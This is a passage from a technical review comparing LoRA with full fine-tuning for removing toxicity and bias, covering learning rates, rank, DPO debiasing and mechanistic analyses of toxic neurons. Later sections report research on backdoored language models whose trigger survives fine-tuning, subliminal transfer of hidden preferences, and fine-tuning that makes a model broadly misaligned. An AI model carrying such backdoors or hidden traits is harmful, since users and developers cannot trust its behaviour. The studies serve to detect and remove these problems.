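Das and colleagues reported that low rank widened accuracy gaps between groups, while Ding and colleagues found no consistent effect. Ding and colleagues' result is more reliable because it comes from repeated runs, real social groups and models that had learned the task equally well. Model size may explain part of the disagreement. The effect appeared in GPT-2, a small, weak model by the standards of 2024, but was nearly absent in OPT 1.3B, just as the unfairness in ViT-Base disappeared with a larger model. Class imbalance may also matter, because Das and colleagues deliberately made one class rare, while Ding and colleagues used their datasets roughly as they were. LoRA could therefore still do worse on a group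 with very few examples.

Ding and colleagues themselves warn that finding no evidence of unfairness doesn't prove that LoRA is fair.

### Inherited bias in BA-LoRA

*BA-LoRA* (Chang, Chang and Wu, 2026) seems at first to support the case against LoRA. It argues that low-rank methods can worsen "Catastrophic Inheritance", a term from Chen and colleagues (2024) for the way models inherit flaws from their pretraining data. The paper counts social bias among these flaws, along with noise and unbalanced data. It suggests that LoRA may be unable to correct them because it can change the model in so few directions.

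Their method adds three terms to the training objective. One keeps the model's output close to that of the original model, another discourages it from giving too much weight to a few answers, and the last favours simple patterns over noisy ones. They report better results than ordinary LoRA in mathematics, programming and language understanding. None of their tests measures toxicity or stereotypes.

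The experiment that Chang and colleagues describe as being about bias uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral. They kept all the pairs in which the second sentence follows, 10% of the neutral pairs and 1% of the contradictions. After training on this data, the model recognised only 5.8% of contradictions with ordinary LoRA and 61.7% with BA-LoRA, a large improvement in handling rare labels. But the researchers created the imbalance in the fine-tuning data, so the model did not inherit it from pretraining. They also give no result for full fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show that low rank made the problem worse.

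Chang and colleagues' evidence about pretraining comes from comparing two models. BA-LoRA beat the best rival low-rank method by 3.26 points with T5, which was trained on lightly filtered web text, and by 1.11 points with RoBERTa, whose training text was more carefully chosen. They call the result suggestive, and the models also differ in architecture and training objective. Even a controlled version of this experiment would be about noise in the training data rather than prejudice.

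BA-LoRA might be a poor choice for detoxification. Its term that rewards a model for staying close to the original would also discourage changes to the original's toxic answers. Chang and colleagues present this closeness as a benefit. On ordinary text, the perplexity of Llama-2 7B rose from 5.42 before fine-tuning to 5.68 after BA-LoRA, compared with 7.12 after the rival method. This is useful for preserving a model's general knowledge, but someone trying to remove a bias would have to make sure the extra term did not preserve that too.

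### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the detoxification experiment by Das and colleagues on a model from 2025 or 2026. Several studies have compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on related problems, with mixed results.

The closest comparison is a small test by Ferrara and colleagues, who had trained models on preferences from annotators with a shared bias towards certain names. Before using LoRA on a larger model, they tested it at rank 32 on a model with half a billion parameters and found that it behaved like full fine-tuning. Ordinary preference training raised their two measures of bias from about 0.5 to 0.95 and 0.99 with LoRA, and to 0.96 and 0.99 with full fine-tuning. Their corrected training method prevented 93% and 84% of that increase with LoRA, compared with 90% and 79% with full fine-tuning. The LoRA and fully fine-tuned models had also moved almost equally far from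 the original model.

Ferrara and colleagues showed that LoRA can learn a bias, or avoid learning one, as well as full fine-tuning can, although LoRA needed ten times the learning rate. The detoxification experiments with unfavorable results for LoRA had not raised its learning rate this much. However, Ferrara and colleagues used only one random seed, and the bias they studied came from the new training data. Removing a bias that has been in the model since pretraining may be harder.

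*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* compared LoRA and full fine-tuning for detecting unsafe prompts, and the results depended on the type of model and on what it had to produce. On one set of unfamiliar prompts, full fine-tuning scored 69.6 and LoRA 63.8 with an encoder, a model built to analyse text. With a text-generating model that had to give a reason for its verdict, full fine-tuning scored 68.7 and LoRA 69.0. These figures are only indirectly relevant to detoxification, because a model can learn to recognise toxic text without becoming less likely to write it.

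Other recent work adds bad behaviour to a model instead of removing it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares LoRA and full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B, a much larger model than those in the 2024 experiments. It trains the model on insecure code or bad medical advice to see whether this causes wider misbehaviour. Jeliński and colleagues also trained three families of models with both methods and measured toxicity on ToxiGen, but they did this to test an internal measure of bias, not to find out which method left more toxicity.

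*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) is larger, with 235 fine-tuned versions of four instruction-tuned models, but it compares only parameter-efficient methods. It tests whether fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model less safe or less fair. LoRA and a related method generally did less harm than methods that train artificial prompts. Like the work of Ding and colleagues, it measures side effects, so it can't show how well LoRA removes existing toxicity.

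Some researchers use LoRA to reduce bias on the assumption that it works as well as full fine-tuning. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) fine-tuned models on text with and without gender bias, a useful control that separates the effect of the cleaned data from the effect of fine-tuning itself. It used LoRA because earlier work had found that it performed comparably to full fine-tuning, but did not test whether this was also true for removing bias.

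## Rank, learning rate and size of the update as causes

An adapter could leave old behaviour in place for three reasons. Its rank may be too low, limiting the directions in which it can change each weight matrix. It may have had too little training because the learning rate was low, the batches were large or the run was short. Finally, the finished update may be too small relative to the original weights, or may point in directions that have little effect on the unwanted behaviour.

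A developer needs a larger adapter or full fine-tuning if rank is the limit, but changing a few settings may be enough if the limit is training. These explanations overlap, because a low learning rate produces a weak update at any rank.

### How much a small adapter can learn

In September 2025, Thinking Machines compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. It trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following and reasoning data, and tried a range of learning rates for every rank. The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the weights at each update, so comparing the methods at a single rate can favour one of them.

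High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning learned at almost the same pace. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Thinking Machines attributes this to capacity, because an adapter with few weights can store only a limited amount of information about the training data. The loss keeps falling after that, but more slowly.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide for users of its training service, gives the very rough rule that LoRA should produce good results if the adapter has at least as many trainable weights as the training answers have tokens. By that rule, even a very low rank should be ample for training on counterfactual completions. For example, 5,000 completions of 20 tokens each contain 100,000 tokens. A rank-2 adapter on just two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of Llama-2 7B's 32 layers has 32 × 2 × 16,384 weights,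 or about a million, which is about ten times what the rule requires.

The rule comes from experiments that measured how well models predicted text, not how toxic they were. It concerns the capacity to learn the training examples, and a model could learn all of them and still be abusive in response to a new prompt. But the rule makes it hard to believe that a rank-2 adapter failed to learn a few thousand short, polite sentences because it lacked capacity.

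The location of the trainable weights can matter more than their number. Hu and colleagues recommended adapting only the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens. Thinking Machines got much better results by adapting the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on attention alone did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward layers, although each had about 250 million weights. Researchers who adapt only attention could therefore attribute a problem to low rank when a higher rank would not solve it.

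The type of training also affects how much capacity an adapter needs. When Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning on maths problems, a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. The only training signal was whether each answer was right, which is about one bit per attempt. Roughly 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each provide about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about three million weights. Thinking Machines did not test DPO.

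### Learning rate, batch size and the first few updates

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines fitted a formula to 14 models and got a ratio of 9.8, but it has no good theory to explain this number. One derivation it tried gives a ratio of the model's hidden size divided by $2\alpha$, which is 64 for a hidden size of 4,096 and $\alpha = 32$. The *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA, and wrongly conclude that LoRA works poorly.

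Short runs seem to need an even higher learning rate, around 15 times the full fine-tuning rate for runs of fewer than about 100 updates, though Thinking Machines calls its evidence for this anecdotal. This is probably because $B$ starts at zero. Changes to $A$ have almost no effect on the model until $B$ has grown, so LoRA learns slowly at first, and a short run may end before learning speeds up.

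Batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update. On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batches grew, and raising the rank did not help. With batches of 32, the gap was smaller and shrank over time. Thinking Machines suspects that LoRA's product of two matrices is harder to optimise than the single matrix used in full fine-tuning. Both methods did best with small batches, so a developer can usually avoid the problem by using them.

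Rank itself has surprisingly little influence at the start of training, because of the factor $1/r$ in the usual LoRA formula. If $b_i$ is a column of $B$ and $a_i^\top$ the matching row of $A$, the update is an average of $r$ terms:

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA \;=\; \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top}$$

All the terms start from the same random distribution, so after one training step they have the same expected value, and their average has that value too, however many terms there are. Thinking Machines found the early learning curves for different ranks so similar that the researchers worried a bug was keeping the rank setting from taking effect. The best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

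Without the $1/r$ factor, the update is a sum of $r$ terms and grows with $r$. A rank-64 adapter would initially change the model about 32 times as fast as a rank-2 adapter at the same learning rate. The same happens if a developer raises $\alpha$ in proportion to the rank, as is common.

### What this implies for the 2024 toxicity experiment

Das and colleagues used a shared learning rate of 0.00005 in their detoxification experiment. Even with 5,000 training examples, their single pass in batches of 256 would make only about 20 updates.

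Twenty updates at a learning rate of 0.00005 is very little training for an adapter. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves each trainable number by roughly the learning rate at each update. The adapter matrix $B$ starts at zero, so its entries would be no larger than about 20 × 0.00005 = 0.001 by the end of the run. At ten times the learning rate, they could reach that size in two updates.

Full fine-tuning, by contrast, could move every original weight by 0.001 directly. LoRA changes a weight by multiplying entries of $B$ by entries of $A$, and the entries of $A$ usually start below 1/64 in a matrix of this size. Before any scaling, a rank-2 adapter could therefore change a weight by at most about 0.00003 (2 × 0.001 × 0.016), about a thirtieth as much. Scaling by $\alpha/r$ would make up some of the difference, depending on $\alpha$.

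The improvement with rank may have a similar cause. Das and colleagues write the LoRA update as the product of the two matrices, without a $1/r$ factor. If their software also left out this factor, or if they raised $\alpha$ along with the rank, the higher ranks effectively had a higher learning rate. That would explain why the higher-rank models moved further from the original model and lost more of its toxicity. If the software did divide by the rank and they kept $\alpha$ fixed, 20 updates should have produced nearly the same model at every rank, which is not what they found.

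This conclusion is an inference from combining the two sets of results, and neither Das and colleagues nor Thinking Machines draws it. It also depends on assumptions about dataset size and software. A direct test would repeat the experiment with smaller batches, more passes and a separately tuned learning rate for each rank and for full fine-tuning. If rank 2 still left more toxicity, rank would be the likely cause.

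A shortage of updates is a weaker explanation for the results in the other half of the same paper, on classifying reviews. Das and colleagues trained GPT-2 for five passes with batches of 16, and one pass through the full set of 25,000 film reviews would take more than 1,500 updates. Removing some of the reviews would reduce that number, but it would still be far above 20. An unsuitable learning rate could still have contributed to the accuracy gaps.

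### A tuned adapter and a planted bias

Ferrara and colleagues (September 2026) provide the most relevant direct test of the learning-rate explanation, because they compared two LoRA learning rates with full fine-tuning. In their experiment with signed answers, the sixty simulated annotators varied in how biased they were, but on average they favoured names that suggest a woman or a Black person by about 1.0 in log-odds. Given two equally good answers, an average annotator would therefore choose the one with the favoured name with odds of about 2.7 to 1.

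DPO greatly amplified this preference. The half-billion-parameter model gave women's names a probability of 0.96, or odds of about 27 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which Ferrara and colleagues trained with LoRA, reached 0.97 and 0.99.

DPO cannot separate a shared bias from a real difference in quality, so it treats the bias as a reward of about 1.0. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in this experiment, its ideal solution would change the odds by the factor of 22,000 calculated earlier, but training stopped well short of that. The strength of a bias in the labels does not determine how much of it a model learns. Real annotators favoured long answers and Markdown about equally, but DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer and barely changed how often it used Markdown.

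Their corrected method, BA-DPO, adds a number $\theta_k$ to the loss for each annotator $k$. With $g$ as before for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,] + \theta_k\,\Delta\big)\Big]$$

$\Delta$ is 1 if only the preferred answer has the favoured kind of name, −1 if only the rejected answer does, and 0 otherwise. The method learns $\theta_k$ along with the model. When $\theta_k$ is positive, the annotator's bias partly explains a vote for the favoured kind of name, so that vote changes the model less, while a vote against it changes the model more.

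The rank-32 test on the small model also tried LoRA at a second, higher learning rate. The table shows the probability of each favoured kind of name, and how much of the increase under ordinary DPO the corrected method prevented (for women's names, then for Black-coded names).

| Training | Learning rate | Women's names | Black-coded names | Increase prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.498 | 0.517 | – |
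| Full, DPO | 0.0000005 | 0.964 | 0.992 | – |
| Full, BA-DPO | 0.0000005 | 0.545 | 0.616 | 90%, 79% |
| LoRA, DPO | 0.000005 (10×) | 0.952 | 0.988 | – |
| LoRA, BA-DPO | 0.000005 (10×) | 0.529 | 0.592 | 93%, 84% |
| LoRA, DPO | 0.00002 (40×) | 0.996 | 0.998 | – |
| LoRA, BA-DPO | 0.00002 (40×) | 0.637 | 0.734 | 72%, 55% |

LoRA matched full fine-tuning when its learning rate was ten times as high. At 40 times, it learned slightly more of the bias, and the correction prevented much less of it. Ferrara and colleagues explain that the model learned the bias before $\theta_k$ had grown enough to account for it. Someone who had tried only the highest rate might have concluded that debiasing works poorly with LoRA.

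BA-DPO is not designed to remove a bias that the original model already had. By default, it keeps the rate at which that model used a kind of name, because the votes cannot be used to tell whether such names deserve a higher reward or all the annotators share a bias towards them. It also corrects only the attributes that the developer declares. When the researchers declared gender but not race, it prevented 28% of the gender bias and 1% of the racial bias.

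Ferrara and colleagues also tried to remove a bias after a model had learned it. They took the small models that DPO had biased and trained them further on pairs of their own answers that differed only in the name, with a fixed offset in the loss that should have brought both probabilities to 0.50. After 1,000 updates, the first model they treated had reached 0.74 for women's names and 0.75 for Black-coded names. They had to increase the offset to get averages of 0.50 and 0.47 across three models. Full fine-tuning left every weight free to change, and they attribute the remaining bias to the limited amount of training.

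### Tuning both methods in the same way

Raising LoRA's learning rate is not always the right correction, as *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* shows. This October 2026 study trained models with 400 million parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe. It used 29,095 prompts and trained most versions 15 times with different random seeds. Before the main runs, the researchers decided to call LoRA and full fine-tuning equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lay within two percentage points either way. (Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.)

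The first comparison used learning rates in the conventional ratio, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. With an encoder, full fine-tuning led by 2.1 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.0, so the test was inconclusive. With a text-generating model that gave only a verdict, full fine-tuning led by 2.7 or 2.8 points, depending on how the model gave the verdict.

They then trained the encoder at six learning rates with each method and compared the results on prompts held out from both training and the main test. LoRA was much more sensitive to the rate. It scored between 86% and 87% at the lower rates, 84% at its original rate, and only 68% at five times that rate. Full fine-tuning still scored 83% at five times its original rate. Both methods did best at a quarter of their original rates, so the ratio between their best rates was still ten to one. The original rates had been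 too high for both methods, but only LoRA had done much worse as a result.

With the new learning rates, the encoder scored 84.4% with LoRA and 84.1% with full fine-tuning. The interval for the difference was entirely within one point of zero, so the two were equivalent. LoRA's results also became more consistent, with the standard deviation between runs falling from 2.0 points to 0.7. The researchers did not tune the learning rate for the text-generating model, so its gap might or might not have closed in the same way.

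LoRA's best learning rate in the prompt-safety study was 0.00005, the same rate that Das and colleagues used. This doesn't show that the rate suited their experiment, because the prompt-safety study made 1,818 updates with batches of 16. At the same learning rate, an adapter can move about 90 times as far in 1,818 updates as in 20.

The content of the training outputs also affected the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. At the original learning rates, training the text-generating model to add a one-sentence reason after each verdict raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points and closed the gap. Adding a sentence of the same length with no real content did not help. The gap therefore depends partly on how much useful information each example contains, and classification results may exaggerate it for detoxification, where the training examples are whole sentences.

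### An update too weak to outweigh the original

In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) offer a different explanation, based on the size and direction of the finished update. They studied backdoors, behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a trigger. In their main example, a classifier works normally unless the text contains the meaningless token "mn", which makes it give the attacker's chosen answer. They fine-tuned such models on clean data and measured how often the trigger still worked. In this table, RoRA is their modified version of LoRA.

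| Model and task | Full | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 78% | 100% | 7% |
| BERT, product reviews | 43% | 93% | 3% |
| BERT, grammar | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 14% | 100% | 6% |
| RoBERTa, product reviews | 46% | 100% | 7% |
| RoBERTa, grammar | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| LLaMA, film reviews | 34% | 100% | 2% |
| LLaMA, product reviews | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| LLaMA, grammar | 100% | 100% | 30% |

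Ordinary LoRA almost never removed the backdoor. Full fine-tuning did better on the film reviews but failed completely on the grammar task, so training every weight did not guarantee removal either.

To explain the difference, Luong and Chen use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part takes the input's component along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The largest singular value is the most the matrix can stretch any input. A LoRA update of rank $r$ has at most $r$ such parts, but the rank does not limit the size of their singular values.

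Suppose that the original weights push a triggered input towards the attacker's answer, while the update pushes it towards the correct one. The correct answer wins when the second push is larger. Luong and Chen prove a version of this for a linear classifier. If $s$ is the factor that multiplies the update (normally $\alpha/r$), the model forgets the backdoor when $s$ exceeds

$$s^{\star} = \frac{\rho_{bd}}{\rho_{cl}-\rho_{tr}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{pre}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}$$

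Here $\sigma_{pre}$ and $\sigma_{\Delta}$ are the largest singular values of the original weights and of the update. The three $\rho$ terms are fractions of the largest possible push. $\rho_{bd}$ is the original weights' push towards the attacker's answer on a triggered input, $\rho_{cl}$ is the update's push towards the correct answer on a clean input, and $\rho_{tr}$ is how much the trigger can alter the update's push. The result requires $\rho_{cl}$ to be larger than $\rho_{tr}$. (The paper defines $\rho_{bd}$ only as a minimum, but the proof works only if it is the exact value or a maximum.)

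In an invented example, the largest singular value is 20 for the original weights and 0.5 for the update. If $\rho_{bd}$ is 0.3, $\rho_{cl}$ is 0.6 and $\rho_{tr}$ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.3 / (0.6 − 0.2) × (20 / 0.5), or 30. An adapter with a scaling factor of 4 would be far below it. If more training made the update four times as strong, the threshold would drop from 30 to 7.5. If a better direction reduced $\rho_{tr}$ to zero instead, the threshold would drop from 30 to 20.

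In every layer of the trained BERT and RoBERTa models, the update's largest singular value was much smaller than that of the original weights. Its main direction was also slightly similar to the strongest directions in the original weights, which could include directions that respond to the trigger.

The clearest evidence against rank as the cause is an experiment in which Luong and Chen multiplied a trained LoRA update for LLaMA by larger and larger factors. At first the backdoor worked almost every time, and then its success rate fell sharply, as expected if the update has to reach a threshold size. The rank and the training were the same throughout, so a low-rank update could suppress the backdoor if it was large enough. However, at a factor of 128 the model also became less accurate on clean text.

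RoRA makes three changes to LoRA. During training, it randomly switches off 10% of the original weights, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also penalises updates that overlap with directions in the original weights. After training, it enlarges the update until its largest singular value matches that of the original matrix. Switching off weights contributed most in several of the tests. For LLaMA on film reviews, it reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to 23% on its own, while the overlap penalty reduced it to 77% and all three changes together reduced it to 2%. RoRA was less reliable when the trigger was a whole sentence, which still worked 60% of the time with BERT and 75% with RoBERTa on the grammar task.

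The success of the random switching suggests that the updates were weak partly because the model had little left to learn. Before any fine-tuning on the new task, the poisoned BERT model already classified 76% of the film reviews and 86% of the product reviews correctly. When a model makes few errors, training changes the adapter little, so the update stays small. In that respect, the spectral account describes the effect of insufficient training on the weights.

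*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the idea that LoRA updates are weak. It reports that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, adds new high-ranking singular vectors, called "intruder dimensions", to the weight matrices. Shrinking these after training made the models better at predicting text like that in their pretraining data, with little loss on the new task. The additions were therefore strong enough to make a model forget some of what it had learned in pretraining.

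Both findings could be true. A large weight matrix has thousands of singular values, and a new one can be larger than most of them but still far smaller than the largest. An adapter could then be strong enough to damage general knowledge but too weak to override a dominant unwanted response, or it could change the weights in the wrong direction to do so. If so, enlarging a trained adapter's update to remove more toxicity could do further damage to general knowledge.

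### From backdoors to toxicity learned in pretraining

Part of the spectral account should apply to detoxification. Clean reviews contain no trigger, so training on them does not directly optimize the adapter to change the trigger's effect. Similarly, training on polite answers to mild prompts does little to change how the model continues a hostile one. In both cases, a stronger or more general update is more likely to affect inputs absent from the training data.

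But a backdoor links one rare cue to one answer, while many prompts can lead a base model to many kinds of abuse. An update might outweigh the original response to one prompt but not another, so toxicity is unlikely to disappear at a single threshold. The proof also covers only a linear classifier, and Luong and Chen acknowledge that it has yet to be extended to nonlinear models. Their experiments did not include open-ended text generation.

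Detoxification is also easier in one way, because developers know roughly what they want to remove. Luong and Chen distinguish cancelling an unwanted response directly from overpowering it with correct ones. They study only the second, since someone cleaning a poisoned model usually does not know the trigger. A developer with toxic prompts and harmless replacements can train against the toxic response itself. RoRA's overlap penalty might hinder this, because an update has to overlap with a toxic direction in the original weights to cancel it.

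### Traits that spread more at low rank

All three explanations assume that a low-rank adapter changes a model too little. Two studies from 2026 found that some unwanted traits spread more under LoRA than under full fine-tuning.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) studied how a model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. Then they trained a "student", which started as the same model, on 25,800 of those sequences and asked it to name its favourite animal. The student named the cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after training with a rank-1 adapter.

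Feng and colleagues saw transfer fall steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256, but only after they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. An earlier study had used one rate for all ranks and found that middle ranks transferred the preference best. The lowest ranks had hardly moved towards the preference at that rate because they needed a much higher one. Comparing ranks at a single rate could therefore have suggested that rank 1 was too small to learn the preference, when it actually learned it best. The same mistake may explain the rank trend in the 2024 toxicity experiment.

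Feng and colleagues think that low rank acts as regularization, a restriction that pushes training towards simpler solutions. Loving cats may be a simple overall change that makes all the number sequences slightly more likely, whereas a model with more freedom can memorise individual sequences. Other restrictions had the same effect. With a penalty on large weights, a rank-256 adapter picked up the preference at least about as strongly as an unpenalised rank-8 adapter. In a related experiment with DPO, a higher $\beta$, which holds the model closer to its starting point, also increased transfer.

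The difference between the methods depended on the amount of data. With 500,000 sequences, the model acquired the preference strongly at every rank and with full fine-tuning. The researchers reported each rank at the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so a trait may spread less in a typical training run than their figures suggest.

The other study, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (July 2026), is closer to toxicity. It trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws, then tested it on open-ended questions unrelated to code. Earlier research had found that this kind of training can make models broadly hostile, with answers that include misogyny. Across four training runs of each method, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after rank-32 LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. A fifth pair of runs also showed more misalignment with LoRA,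 although one of the four LoRA runs in the main comparison showed no effect.

The gap between the two methods is not explained by their different learning rates in the main comparison. When LoRA was trained at the same rate as full fine-tuning, 3.5% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.1% for full fine-tuning.

With LoRA, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. The share of answers with insecure code, which the adapters were meant to learn, rose unevenly from 1.4% to 5.4%. The persona study suggests that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training moves the model towards a harmful "persona" that already exists in the weights and tends to produce such code.

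The weights give some support for this. LoRA's update lay along the persona direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. But the difference disappeared when the researchers built a persona direction from separate data. The effect of rank was also absent in the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and the rank comparison at 32 billion used one run per rank. Full fine-tuning was not generally safer either, since about 22% of the 32B model's answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice.

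These results suggest that a low-rank adapter may learn fewer details of its training data but more of any broad tendency that fits the data, rather than simply learning less. This could help detoxification if the tendency is general politeness, since the adapter might then behave well on prompts unlike those it trained on. It could also be harmful if the model that wrote the polite answers has a hidden bias. Das and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on answers from Tulu, which is itself a fine-tuned Llama-2 7B. Feng and colleagues expect hidden preferences to pass most strongly between models that share a starting model, though probably little passed in this case because there were so few updates. But a developer who corrects the learning rate so that the adapter learns to be polite should check what else it has learned from the same answers.

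## Toxic components that stay in the weights

Comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning treat full fine-tuning as the standard. That standard is weaker than it appears if training every weight also leaves the toxicity in the model and only keeps it out of the output. Several groups have investigated whether this happens by examining the insides of models, mostly comparing them before and after DPO.

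### Suppression and removal

Suppression changes what a model produces but leaves the components that produced the toxic text in place. Removal eliminates the influence of the toxic training data on the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating suppression and removal as interchangeable causes confusion about what a method can achieve.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removal, and they define it strictly. If $D$ is the training data and $F$ is the part to be forgotten, the treated model should be practically indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch without $F$:

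$$\operatorname{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D\setminus F})\big)\le\tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the treated model and $\Theta_{D\setminus F}$ is the retrained model. Training involves chance, so $\mathcal{L}$ denotes the distribution of models that each procedure can yield. Dist is the measure of difference the researcher chooses, and $\tau$ is the tolerance.

For toxicity, $F$ would be every toxic document in the pretraining data. Detoxification usually starts from a policy about what the model should write rather than from such a list. Yoon and colleagues regard that as a different but important problem. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, calls suppression the more pragmatic option, because true removal often requires changing all the weights and is hard to guarantee.

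A lower toxicity rate doesn't show whether fine-tuning removed a model's toxic components or only suppressed them. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined the internal layers of image classifiers after 12 unlearning methods and found that most of the methods had left the supposedly forgotten information in the middle layers. In language models, researchers have looked mainly in the feed-forward layers.

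### How a neuron pushes towards toxic words

A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to the hidden state $x$, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the hidden state when it responds:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(k_i\cdot x)$$

The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. The result, $m_i$, is the neuron's activation. Newer models such as Llama calculate activations in a slightly more complicated way, but their layers also add up value vectors.

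A value vector makes some words more likely and others less. If $e_w$ is the model's output vector for the word $w$, then adding $m_i v_i$ multiplies the word's probability, before rescaling, by $\exp(m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i)$. Suppose $e_w\cdot v_i$ is 0.5 for some insult. At an activation of $m_i = 2$, the neuron makes the insult about 2.7 times as likely relative to a word it does not affect. At $m_i = 0$, the neuron has no effect, even if its value vector promotes offensive words.

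Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used a linear probe to find neurons associated with toxicity among the roughly 98,000 neurons in GPT-2 medium. They trained the probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then compared the probe's weights, which define a direction in the space of hidden states, with every neuron's value vector and kept the 128 most similar vectors.

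Many of these vectors promoted abusive words. One in layer 19 promoted swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and one in layer 12 promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Others mainly promoted sexual words, so the toxicity the probe measured included more than abuse.

The similarity in direction could be a coincidence, so Lee and colleagues tested whether the vectors affected the output. They gave GPT-2 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that provoke extremely toxic text and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective. The average score was 0.453. It fell to 0.305 when they subtracted the layer-19 vector from the final hidden state, and to 0.245 when they subtracted the probe's direction instead. Both changes made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

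### What DPO changed in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues then detoxified the model with DPO, without freezing any weights. They built 24,576 training pairs from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's most probable one, and the rejected continuation was one they steered towards toxicity with the probe. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

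Fine-tuning hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic value vectors would therefore still have promoted the same words if activated.

The toxic neurons were less active after DPO because it had shifted the hidden states that reached them, which now matched their keys less closely. In an invented example, a toxic neuron's key has a dot product of 0.5 with the hidden state, which gives an activation of about 0.35. If DPO shifts the hidden state so that the dot product falls to −0.3, the activation falls to about −0.11. The neuron then pushes the output weakly away from insults, although its key and value vectors have not changed.

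Lee and colleagues call this shift an "offset" and trace it to tiny changes across many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons' value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. They still contributed to the offset because most of the neurons were inactive, with slightly negative activations, and multiplying a vector by a negative number reverses its direction.

They also recovered the original level of toxicity from the detoxified model, so full fine-tuning had clearly suppressed the toxicity rather than removed it.

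The weights changed so little partly because of how Lee and colleagues trained the model. They used a learning rate of 0.000001 and made about 1,500 updates (6,000 pairs in batches of four). Even if every update moved a weight in the same direction, that weight would change by only about 0.0015. They suspect that the changes also stayed small because DPO keeps the model close to the original. More aggressive training might have altered the toxic vectors, but it would probably have damaged the model's other abilities more.

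### A reduction spread over many neurons

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (November 2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues corrected part of this account. The team, which included Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier paper, repeated the DPO experiment on GPT-2 medium and three larger models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B). They used a learning rate ten times as high, but the value vectors again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals.

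They used activation patching to measure how much of the improvement came from toxic neurons activating less. In the original model, they set the activations of chosen neurons to the average values those neurons had after DPO and left everything else unchanged. If lower activation of toxic neurons explained DPO's effect, patching only those neurons should have reproduced it.

| Model | Original toxicity | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | Probe direction subtracted | DPO |
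|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.310 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.335 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.350 | 0.191 |

(These scores come from Detoxify, so they are not comparable with the Perspective scores above.)

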